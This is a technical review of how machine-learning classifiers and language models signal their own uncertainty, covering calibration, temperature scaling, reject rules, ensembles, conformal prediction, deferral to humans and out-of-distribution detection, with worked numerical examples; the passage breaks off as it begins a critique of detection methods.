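# Whether machine-learning models can identify their own knowledge gaps and biases, and what this means for trusting their outputs

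## What it means for a model to know its own limits

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such models sort photographs, screen web pages and suggest diagnoses, and language models write text. All of them make mistakes. If people could tell which outputs were likely to be wrong, they could check those and rely on the rest. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model can identify gaps in its own knowledge, and biases it acquired in training, well enough for people to decide when to trust it.

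The simplest model on which to study the problem is a classifier, which assigns each input one label from a fixed list.

### How a classifier learns

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard set-up of supervised learning, in which a model learns from pairs such as a photograph and its correct label. A loss function measures how bad each wrong prediction is, and training adjusts the model until the average loss over the examples is low. The developer wants a low average loss over all the cases the model will ever meet, but nobody can compute that, so training uses the average over the examples instead.

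The substitution works if the examples are a fair sample of the cases to come. The population the examples come from is called the training distribution, and an input from any other population is out-of-distribution (OOD). Dietterich (2017) points out in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* that learning theory offers guarantees only when the training cases and the later cases share one distribution.

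A neural-network classifier computes a raw score for every label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of label k = exp(score k) / [exp(score 1) + … + exp(score N)]

Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier gives a photograph a score of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Exponentiating the scores gives about 54.6 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 57.3, gives probabilities of 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog". The larger figure is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer being right.

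These probabilities always add up to 1 across the labels on the list, and the list has no label for "none of these". Given a photograph of a teapot, the classifier still assigns at least 50% to either "cat" or "dog". The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of −6 and −9 produce the same 95% as 4 and 1, even if the low pair came from an image that resembles neither animal.

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) found that only a small fraction of inputs from unfamiliar classes produce a near-even split of probability across the known labels; a network labeled a picture of rocks a baseball. Adding an "other" label helps with the odd objects developers thought to collect, but they cannot collect examples of everything.

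Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common family of networks can become more confident far from the training data, where they should be less confident. The scores in these networks consist of straight-line pieces. Far enough from the training data, in almost any direction, an input reaches the last piece, where the scores change in proportion to distance. A gap of 3 between the top two scores becomes roughly 30 at ten times the distance, and softmax turns a gap of 30 into near certainty. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues also proved that RBF networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples, fall back to nearly equal probabilities far from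 the data.

A language model also applies softmax, over a list of possible next words or pieces of words. It can write "I don't know" because those words are on the list, but whether it does so when it should depends on its training.

### The white dog

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of an error that is not caused by the lack of a "none of these" option. The training photographs show black dogs, and white and brown cats. The classifier can use features such as nose shape, whiskers, eye shape and colour, but colour alone separates the two animals perfectly in this collection. A model that uses only colour makes no training errors, so minimising the loss does not require it to use the other features. Given a photograph of a white dog, the classifier labels it a cat with high confidence.

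An "other" label would not have helped, because "dog" was already on the list. The fault came from the training distribution, in which every dog was black. Testing the classifier on new photographs from the same source would not have exposed this, because colour predicts the label perfectly there too.

Lakkaraju and colleagues reproduced the situation with 25,000 real images of cats and dogs. They removed the black cats and all dogs that were not black from the half used for training. Their algorithm for finding confident errors then concentrated on groups such as white chihuahuas and brown dogs. Errors from skewed data tend to cluster like this, which makes searching for them practical.

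The white-dog classifier has a bias, meaning that its outputs are systematically skewed. A biased model might perform worse for one group or show a preference its designers did not intend. Lakkaraju and colleagues use "bias" for the skew in the training data that causes such problems. Both kinds of skew can come from the labels as well as from missing cases. If a model learns to rate job applicants from a prejudiced employer's past decisions, its ratings can match those decisions almost perfectly, and more decisions by the same employer would only confirm the ratings.

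### Known and unknown unknowns

A white dog labeled "cat" is what the literature calls an unknown unknown, though authors mean different things by the term. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, takes the phrase from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary, and uses it for cases where a model has high confidence and is wrong, as distinct from known unknowns, where the model has low confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues adopt this usage.

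Dietterich instead defines known unknowns as uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, as a diagnostic program does when it assigns a probability to each disease. His unknown unknowns are whatever the system's models leave out.

His own group's work at Oregon State University shows how the two definitions can disagree. The group trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 taxonomic groups. Stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the classifier put every one of them into one of the 54 groups. The model doesn't represent twigs at all, so on Dietterich's definition a twig is an unknown unknown, however confident the classification. Some of these objects got low confidence scores, which makes them known unknowns on the other definition, but the scores were too unreliable to be of much use. When the group tried to reject low-confidence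 images, the best balance it found rejected more than 20% of the genuine insects and accepted more than 20% of the foreign objects.

The mismatch also occurs in reverse. Suppose the classifier confidently confuses two stoneflies that both belong to its 54 groups. Attenberg and colleagues would count this as an unknown unknown, whereas Dietterich lists errors inside a model separately from things the model omits. The white dog is hard to place in Dietterich's scheme, because the model had the features and both labels but linked them incorrectly.

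Dietterich's definition suits a designer who wants to find out what the system fails to represent. Users see only the system's output, so the definition based on confidence is more useful for judging whether to trust it. Here, a known unknown is a case the model may get wrong and for which it signals low confidence. An unknown unknown is a case it gets wrong with high confidence, so nothing in the output warns of the error. The threshold for high confidence is somewhat arbitrary; Lakkaraju and colleagues set it at 65%. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) also points out that "uncertain is not unknown".

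### Calibration and ranking

Sorting cases by confidence helps only if confidence is related to accuracy. Calibration is the match between the two. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

Take a classifier that labels ten photographs, five with 80% confidence and five with 60%. If four of the first five and three of the second five are right, confidence matches accuracy at both levels. A second classifier gives the same ten answers with 100% and 90% confidence. It is overconfident, by 20 points on one group and 30 on the other. (Ten cases are far too few to judge a real model, since calibration is a matter of long-run frequencies.)

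Suppose a third classifier gives the same ten answers, each with 70% confidence. It is calibrated because seven are right, but its identical confidence scores can't distinguish the three errors from the correct answers. That requires ranking, which is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

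Here the detector is the model's confidence, and the positive cases are the right answers. Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. For the first classifier, the right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 3. Counting each tie as half gives (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62. The overconfident classifier also gets 0.62, because inflating the confidence values did not change their order. The third gets 0.5. A model can therefore do well on either measure and badly on the other.

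Both measures also depend on which cases they include. Within the white-dog classifier's training distribution, near-total confidence that a white animal is a cat is justified because every white animal there is a cat, but the same confidence is wrong for every white dog. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) accounted for this distinction by calibrating every classifier before searching for confident errors, so that poor calibration could not explain the errors it found.

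### Noise and ignorance

Low confidence can have different causes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but only the Swahili question can be settled in advance, with a dictionary. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, and more data would reduce it.

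The same softmax output of 50% can come from a blurry photograph or from a breed that was rare in the model's training data, but the two problems need different responses. A sharper photograph would fix the first, while the second requires the developer to add more examples. Until then, the model might do better to abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. Epistemic uncertainty doesn't always show up as low confidence. The model confidently classified a white dog as a cat even though its training data left open how to classify one.

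More data reduces a model's uncertainty only if the data are informative about what the model doesn't know. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which all training data come from one region, while the labels in a second region depend on a hidden coin flip about which the first region carries no information. One bit of uncertainty about the second region remains however many examples are collected from the first, but a single observation from the second removes it. The missing white dogs are a similar gap, which another million photographs of black dogs and white cats would not close. Young also shows that if the missing region is merely rare, supplying one example in 10,000, random collection does little to reduce the uncertainty until the sample approaches 10,000 examples.

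Dietterich's twigs raise a further difficulty, since photographs of insects, however varied, cannot show that the list of labels is too short. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls doubt about whether the variables and categories are adequate ontological uncertainty. Researchers disagree even on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a learner that has ruled out all but two opposite possibilities. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum if measured by how far the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain.

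### Holding, reporting and checking

Saying that a model knows its limits can mean that it contains information about them, that it reports this information, or that its reports have been checked and found accurate. A model that meets one of these conditions may not meet the others.

In the image networks that Bendale and Boult studied, the scores computed just before softmax contained information that the softmax confidence left out. A network computes one of these scores for every label. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the hammerhead score and also the scores for other sharks, whales and large fish. An image engineered to be classified as a hammerhead raises the hammerhead score without the usual pattern among the others. Bendale and Boult compared each image's pattern with the average for correctly classified training images, and could reject many images to which softmax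 gave high confidence. The method can miss an unfamiliar fish that closely resembles a shark, because its pattern may be too close to the average to reject.

The white dog may be a worse case. If the classifier registers only colour, a white dog and a white cat produce the same values inside it, and better reporting could not distinguish them. The opposite failure is just as easy to build, since a program can print "90% sure" after every answer without any information to support that figure.

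Checking a model's report requires the right answer from another source. Attenberg and colleagues note that in credit-card fraud, customers supply that answer by complaining. But when a filter meant to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech passes a hateful page as harmless, which is their own example, usually nobody finds out. Suppose that one page in 1,000 is hateful and the filter classifies 95% of both hateful and harmless pages correctly. Among 20,000 pages, about 20 are hateful, and the filter misses one of them. To find it by random inspection, reviewers would have to read all 20,000 pages, including about 1,000 harmless ones that the filter wrongly flagged. An advertiser who buys the filter is unlikely to do that, and so has to rely on the seller's claim about how much hate speech gets through.

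## Confidence, uncertainty and the decision to abstain

An advertiser who cannot read all 20,000 pages could still read the few hundred for which the filter's confidence scores were lowest. This requires usable scores and a cutoff below which to check a page.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident, and Guo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss function. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, raising its confidence in those answers lowers the loss further. In one of their training runs, the network's error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

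Their preferred remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

probability of label k = exp(score k / T) / [exp(score 1 / T) + … + exp(score N / T)]

The cat-or-dog classifier with scores of 4 and 1 had 95% confidence in "cat". With T = 2, the scores become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence drops to 82%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The label with the highest score stays the same at any temperature, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

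The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average loss on labeled examples not used in training. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right label. It is 0.7 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%, so a few confident errors raise T sharply. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that a single best temperature exists as long as the model gets at least one of these examples wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, where every answer has 100% confidence. Choosing T on a small sample where the model happens to make no errors can therefore make overconfidence worse.

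Guo and colleagues measured the benefit of temperature scaling with expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sorted answers into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. If a classifier is overconfident by 20 points in one bin of five photographs and by 30 points in another bin of five, its ECE is 25%. For a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out examples.

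Language models need recalibration too. Mattei and Loureiro note that these models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make their calibration worse.

In Guo's experiments, the held-out images and the test images came from the same distribution. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested the method on two collections of chest X-rays from different hospital systems. They trained two networks to detect two conditions and fitted a temperature for each of the four combinations of network and condition on 202 X-rays from the first collection. The networks were underconfident on that collection, so all four temperatures were below 1. On the second collection, applying these temperatures raised average confidence in wrong answers in all four cases, from 72% to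 76% in one.

The rise is a mathematical consequence of using a temperature below 1, which raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. ECE hardly changed, which is the more useful finding because a hospital that monitored only ECE would not have noticed the rise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar result for models that classify satellite images. After a temperature was fitted on clean images, one group of models still had a calibration error of 0.40 on cloudy images.

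*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes varying the temperature by how an answer's confidence ranks against that of other answers, and reports lower calibration error when the data shift. The method assumes that the shift roughly preserves the order of the confidence values, which fails for white dogs because the errors on them rank near the top in confidence.

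### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs d. If the model is calibrated, an answer with confidence p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when 1 − p is no more than d, or

p ≥ 1 − d

This is Chow's rule, the optimal rule for rejecting cases, which C. K. Chow published in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

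With d = 0.2, an error is five times as costly as an abstention and the threshold is 80%. Take a calibrated two-label classifier and 100 photographs, 20 at each of five confidence levels: 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%. The expected results at different thresholds are:

| Answer if confidence is at least | Share answered | Errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 25 | 25% | 25 |
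| 60% | 80% | 16 | 20% | 20 |
| 70% | 60% | 9 | 15% | 17 |
| 80% | 40% | 4 | 10% | 16 |
| 90% | 20% | 1 | 5% | 17 |

In this example, raising the threshold always lowers the error rate, but the total cost is lowest at 80%. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% means also abstaining on the 20 photographs with 85% confidence, which adds 4 to the total cost and prevents only 3 errors.

In their survey of these methods, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) point out that d is hard to set and depends heavily on the application. A developer can instead set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as it allows, or set the share of cases to answer and minimise the errors. In the table, limiting errors to 10% allows 40 answers, while requiring 60 answers results in a 15% error rate.

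Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. Suppose a model is 90% confident in a set of answers, but only 60% of them are right. At d = 0.2, the rule accepts these answers, and their average loss is 0.4, twice the loss from abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities are faulty, a separate threshold for each label can give a better trade-off.

Even a calibrated model can fall far short of the best possible result. In the batch of 100, the classifier gets 75 photographs right, so a perfect ranking would let it answer 75 with no errors, but the actual ranking produces 9 errors in the first 60. Rabanser and Papernot's *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) attributes some of this gap to noise that no ranking could remove and some to a ranking that puts wrong answers above right ones. Temperature scaling does little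 to improve the ranking, because it never changes the order of the cases when there are two labels and rarely does when there are more. Improving the order takes further information, such as features from inside the network or the outputs of several models.

Abstention can also make a bias worse. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite work by Jones and colleagues showing that abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between social groups. For example, raising the white-dog classifier's threshold removes its doubtful answers about other animals but leaves its confident errors on white dogs. People whose cases a model abstains on may also wait longer for a decision or never get one.

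### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models. In the common version, a deep ensemble, the models have the same design and training data but start from different random settings, so they can learn different rules where more than one fits the data.

Disagreement among the members offers a way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The calculation uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

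entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_N log₂ p_N)

Entropy is 0 bits if one label has all the probability, and 1 bit if two labels have 50% each. The split is then:

- total uncertainty = the entropy of the averaged prediction
- aleatoric part = the average of the members' own entropies
- epistemic part = total − aleatoric

Suppose the ten members of an ensemble classify two photographs. For the first, every member gives "cat" a probability of 50%. The average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. For the second photograph, five members give "cat" 0% and five give it 100%. The average and the total are the same as before, but each member's entropy is 0, so the whole bit is epistemic. Real cases usually lie in between. If five members give 10% and five give 90%, the total is still 1 bit, but each member's entropy is 0.47 bits,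 so the epistemic part is 0.53 bits.

Ten rules all fit the training data. Each gives 50% confidence for the first photograph, so choosing between them would not help. For the second, each rule gives a definite answer but the answers conflict, and more data could show which rule is right. Chow's rule treats the photographs alike because the averaged confidence is 50% for both. Distinguishing the two cases is useful afterwards, when somebody has to choose a remedy.

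This depends on the members having learned different rules. If all ten learn to go by colour, all ten may call a white dog a cat with 99% confidence. The total uncertainty is then 0.08 bits, all of it aleatoric. More generally, epistemic uncertainty has turned out to be a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, ensembles only partly repaired calibration when the satellite images changed. An ensemble of ten also takes about ten times as much computing to train and run as a single model.

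### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees how often the model will be right. Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, by returning a set of labels where an ordinary classifier returns one. A simple version, which Ruggieri and Pugnana describe, works like this:

1. Set aside n labeled cases that played no part in training (the calibration cases), and choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
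2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model assigns a photograph 55% for "wolf", 35% for "dog" and 10% for "fox", the set is {wolf, dog}.

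The set is guaranteed to contain the right label with a probability of at least 1 − α if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that they could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the right label is in the set. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its sets are larger and less useful.

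The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so coverage can be lower for some of them. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier returns both labels for half its photographs. Those sets always contain the right answer, so the guarantee could still hold if the single-label sets were right only 80% of the time. A user who acted only on the single-label sets would then be wrong 20% of the time. Coverage can also be below 90% for one group of people and above it for another.

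The guarantee fails if the new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose the calibration photographs for the white-dog classifier come from the same skewed collection, and the classifier gives the right label a probability of about 99% on nearly all of them. A label then needs a probability of about 99% to enter the set. A photograph of a white dog gets the set {cat}, which omits the right label. If 30% of the new photographs show white dogs and the sets cover the right label for 90% of the rest, overall coverage is 63%. The drop isn't visible in the output, because the method also returns sets with one label when the model is doing well.

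### Conformal abstention for language models

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, adapt the idea to models that answer in free text. There is no fixed list of labels from which to build a set, and one correct answer can have many wordings. Their method therefore applies a conformal cut-off to the decision whether to answer at all. (They also observe that most tests give no credit for abstaining. In Chow's terms that sets d = 1, so guessing always pays.)

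The method gives each answer an uncertainty score. A simple choice is perplexity, which is high if the model gave low probabilities to the words it produced. The developer computes the scores for a set of calibration questions and sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of them, say half, falls below it. The model abstains when a score is above the cut-off. If new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, the model will answer at least half of them, and at most slightly more.

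That guarantee covers only how many questions the model answers. A second one, about accuracy, comes from Bayes' rule:

share of given answers that are right = (share of right answers that pass the cut-off × overall accuracy) / share of questions answered

Suppose a model would answer half of all questions correctly, and the cut-off passes half of its answers, including 80% of the correct ones. Then 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 80% of the answers it gives are correct. Xu and colleagues use the calibration questions to turn this calculation into a lower bound. The bound is less strict than they present it, because the derivation treats accuracy on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy. If the model answers 50 of 100 calibration questions correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 5 percentage points.

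Since the model's accuracy and the share of questions it answers are fixed, the result can improve only by ranking right answers above wrong ones more reliably. Xu and colleagues do this by measuring how strongly the parts of the network thought to store facts influence the answer. They then train a small separate model, on answers already marked right or wrong, to convert these measurements into confidence.

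The tests of the method covered six question sets and three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models got an average of 75.0% of the questions they answered right, the highest of any method compared. For one model, Gemma-3-4B, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across the six sets, against 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity. On a set of common-sense questions, the gain was only 0.01.

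Even under these favourable conditions, a quarter of the answers were still wrong. The calibration and test questions were random splits of the same sets, which guaranteed exchangeability, but there is no such guarantee for the questions users type. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally give customers.

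### Learning to defer

Chow's rule puts the same price on every abstention. In practice somebody often has to decide the case anyway, and that person is better at some cases than others. Learning to defer takes this into account by comparing the model with whoever would take over. If the human is right with probability q and asking costs c, the model should hand over a case when

1 − p > (1 − q) + c

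If the right-hand side is the same for every case, it acts as d and the rule becomes Chow's. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) uses melanoma to show how such a rule can fail. A model is inaccurate on melanomas that lack pigment, so a simple abstention rule passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the model's prediction. With made-up accuracies of 70% for the model and 60% for the doctor, Chow's rule at d = 0.2 hands the case over and raises the chance of error from 30% to 40%.

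Deferring some cases to a human also affects how developers should train the model. Ruggieri and Pugnana report that a model trained to do well on every case may not work best alongside a human. If a doctor handles one kind of case reliably, developers can focus training on the others. But it is difficult to estimate how accurate experts are, because they have usually judged only a small sample of the cases.

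A model can also defer to another model. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a cheap model that handles easy cases and passes difficult ones to a model that uses more information and energy. This saves money, but if both models learned from the same skewed data, the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

Deferral, like the other methods, works less well when the data change. Pearson, Alves and colleagues make this point about deferral in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, and propose switching between deferral strategies according to uncertainty. For example, almost any person would recognise a white dog, but a system trained without white dogs has no data showing that people do better on this case. Because its confidence is high, it does not defer the case to a person.

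### The case for epistemic AI

*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual methods cannot represent ignorance properly. For example, the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1 in 52. Someone handed an unknown deck, which may have jokers, duplicates or missing cards, might also say 1 in 52 for lack of a better estimate. A single probability doesn't show that the first answer is based on knowledge of the deck and the second is a guess.

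They object to Bayesian methods, which start from assumed probabilities for the possible models and update them with data, because the starting assumptions can be arbitrary and bias the results for a long time. Averaging over the models also hides how much they differ. They also argue that ensembles require too much computation for large models or real-time use, and that conformal prediction mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty.

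They propose that models instead produce "second-order" measures of uncertainty. One is an interval, such as a probability between 20% and 90%. Another is a credal set, which contains many probability distributions. A third, the random set, can give weight to "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two. Learning starts from complete ignorance, which evidence gradually reduces. Manchingal and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, four such models generally did better than two Bayesian methods and two kinds of ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images and at combining accuracy with calibration.

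A defender of ensembles can reply that the objection applies to the averaged prediction, not to the ensemble itself. Members that represent different possible decks remain distinct until somebody averages their predictions, and the entropy split measures their disagreement. It gave 0 bits for one of the 50% photographs and 1 bit for the other. Manchingal and colleagues partly agree. They say that Bayesian models with probabilities over probabilities can represent epistemic uncertainty, though this takes a great deal of computation, and that they want to generalise Bayesian methods, not abandon them. The dispute is therefore largely about the amount of computation required and starting assumptions.

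Second-order measures also don't settle when a model should abstain. If a model's confidence is an interval from 60% to 90% and the threshold is 80%, Chow's rule cannot be applied until someone chooses a point in the interval. Manchingal and colleagues reduce a credal set to the single probability at its centre when they compare their models with others. They concede that most of their methods give no coverage guarantee unless combined with conformal prediction, that researchers have no agreed measure for comparing such predictions, and that nobody yet knows whether the methods will scale to the largest models.

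The richer output doesn't make up for the missing photographs either. A credal set will be wide for a white dog only if it still includes a model that classifies by nose shape instead of colour. An ensemble also needs such a member for its predictions to differ on that dog.

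## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Ensembles and credal sets represent uncertainty about which label is right. When a cat-or-dog classifier receives a photograph of an aeroplane, neither label is right, and the user needs a warning that the photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detectors are meant to give that warning. Most of them work with an already trained classifier, computing a single number for each input and flagging the input if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

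The aeroplane is an example of semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class that is not on the classifier's list. In covariate shift, the labels still apply but the inputs look different, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. A classifier may still label images from the new scanner accurately, but it cannot give the right answer for a new class.

### Scores based on the logits

Researchers call the raw scores that go into softmax logits. The simplest detectors use nothing else:

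- maximum softmax probability (MSP) = the largest of the softmax probabilities
- maximum logit = the largest of the logits
- energy = −log[exp(logit 1) + … + exp(logit N)]

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP), a low maximum logit or a high energy counts as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. MSP is also the model's ordinary confidence score. Energy skips the normalising step of softmax, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that it often separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than MSP does.

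Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier receives three photographs:

| Photograph | "Dog" logit | "Cat" logit | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 1 | 0.999 | 8 | −8.0 |
| Aeroplane | 4 | −3 | 0.999 | 4 | −4.0 |
| Fox | 8 | 1 | 0.999 | 8 | −8.0 |

The logits differ by 7 in every row, so MSP is the same for the aeroplane and the dog. Their maximum logits differ, and a threshold of 6 would flag the aeroplane and accept the dog. With one dominant label, energy is almost exactly the maximum logit with its sign reversed. The difference is larger when several labels have high logits. For logits of 8 and 8, the energy is −8.7 rather than −8.

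The fox has the same logits as the dog, so any score computed from the logits alone will be the same for both. Adjusting the temperature or replacing MSP with entropy does not help. This kind of error is most likely for new classes that resemble old ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it the "familiarity trap".

### Distance in feature space

A network computes its logits as weighted sums of features, the numbers in the layer just before them. A network may have hundreds of features and only two logits, so the fox and the dog can have different features even though their logits match. Feature-based detectors look for such differences. The best-known one uses the Mahalanobis distance:

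distance = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the list of features for the new input, μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A large distance suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

If the features vary independently, the formula squares each feature's deviation from the class average, divides it by that feature's variance and adds up the results. Suppose that among dogs one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another 0.5, and the fox is 2 units from the dog average on both. The first feature contributes (2/2)² = 1 and the second (2/0.5)² = 16. The fox's total is therefore 17, well above the average total of 2 for dogs.

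Dividing by variance helps when unfamiliar inputs deviate in features that normally vary little, but otherwise it can hide those inputs. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs without ink marks, then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with them. The Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which does not. The missed marks also lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 9 percentage points for black ink and 20 for purple.

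Anthony and colleagues found that objects were easier to detect when they looked more like the training data, the opposite of what one would expect. To rule out some other difference between the photographs, they digitally recoloured another kind of object, the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs, and the pattern held. They also trained networks on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and found that small bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

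Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on skin images, and most did worse when the ink was a dissimilar colour. On average, methods based on hidden-layer features lost 7.1 points of AUROC, and methods based on the network's final layers lost 1.5. The researchers attribute the larger loss to the division by variance in the distance calculation. Ordinary training images already tend to vary widely along the directions in feature space that encode the ink's colour, so the distance gives those directions little weight. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods, but varying the colours during training did not reliably do so.

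### The familiarity hypothesis

Distances can also fail when unfamiliar inputs are not at the edge of feature space. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) reports a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. A network learned 80 of the categories, and the other 20 served as new classes. Two standard outlier detectors, applied to the network's features, had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. MSP reached 0.67 and the maximum logit 0.72.

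Dietterich and his colleague Guyer had proposed an explanation in 2022. According to their familiarity hypothesis, a network detects only that familiar features are missing, not that something new is present. A network that has never seen an elephant responds weakly to one because the elephant's head fails to activate the features the network has learned, not because the network detects the trunk and tusks as new.

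Most of these features have a positive value when a pattern that was useful in training is present and a value near zero when it is absent. Training moves images of each known class away from the centre of feature space and into their own cluster. An object from a new class activates fewer features, so it tends to stay near the centre. In a network trained on six categories, known objects strongly activated about ten features on average and new objects about six. This lowers the maximum logit, which is a weighted sum of those activations. An outlier detector that looks for points beyond the clusters misses the new objects because they lie between the clusters.

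Dietterich and Guyer then tested whether the missing features belonged to the objects or to the backgrounds. They used photographs in which people had outlined each object. They trained a network on eight categories, such as dogs and trains, and held out seven others, such as cats and buses. They then blurred only the object in each photograph and recorded which features changed, since those features must depend at least partly on the object.

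For 857 photographs of the held-out categories, the researchers calculated how much each type of feature had lowered the maximum logit. Almost all the variation came from features that respond to the presence of an object and count in favour of a label. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, these features accounted for 83% of the fall. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, though blurring leaves an object's outline intact, so it cannot identify features that respond only to the outline.

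The hypothesis predicts false alarms when something hides part of a familiar object, and results on blurred photographs confirmed this. The maximum logit separated known classes from new ones with an AUROC of 0.67 when the photographs of known classes were sharp, but only 0.54 when they were blurry.

It also predicts that detectors will miss additions. An elephant with wings still has every feature of an elephant, so a network that has learned to recognize elephants will label it as one and ignore the wings. If a photograph shows a dog next to some unknown machine, the dog alone can keep the maximum logit high. A self-driving car with such a detector could overlook a strange object in the road because an ordinary car was beside it. Dietterich suggests that catching additions requires a measure of distance or a model of how features occur together. Neither will work unless the network has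 some feature that responds to wings.

### The critique by Li and colleagues

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better scores cannot solve the problem. Logit-based methods measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign, and feature-based methods measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different population, and the paper sets out to show that this difference causes errors no adjustment can remove.

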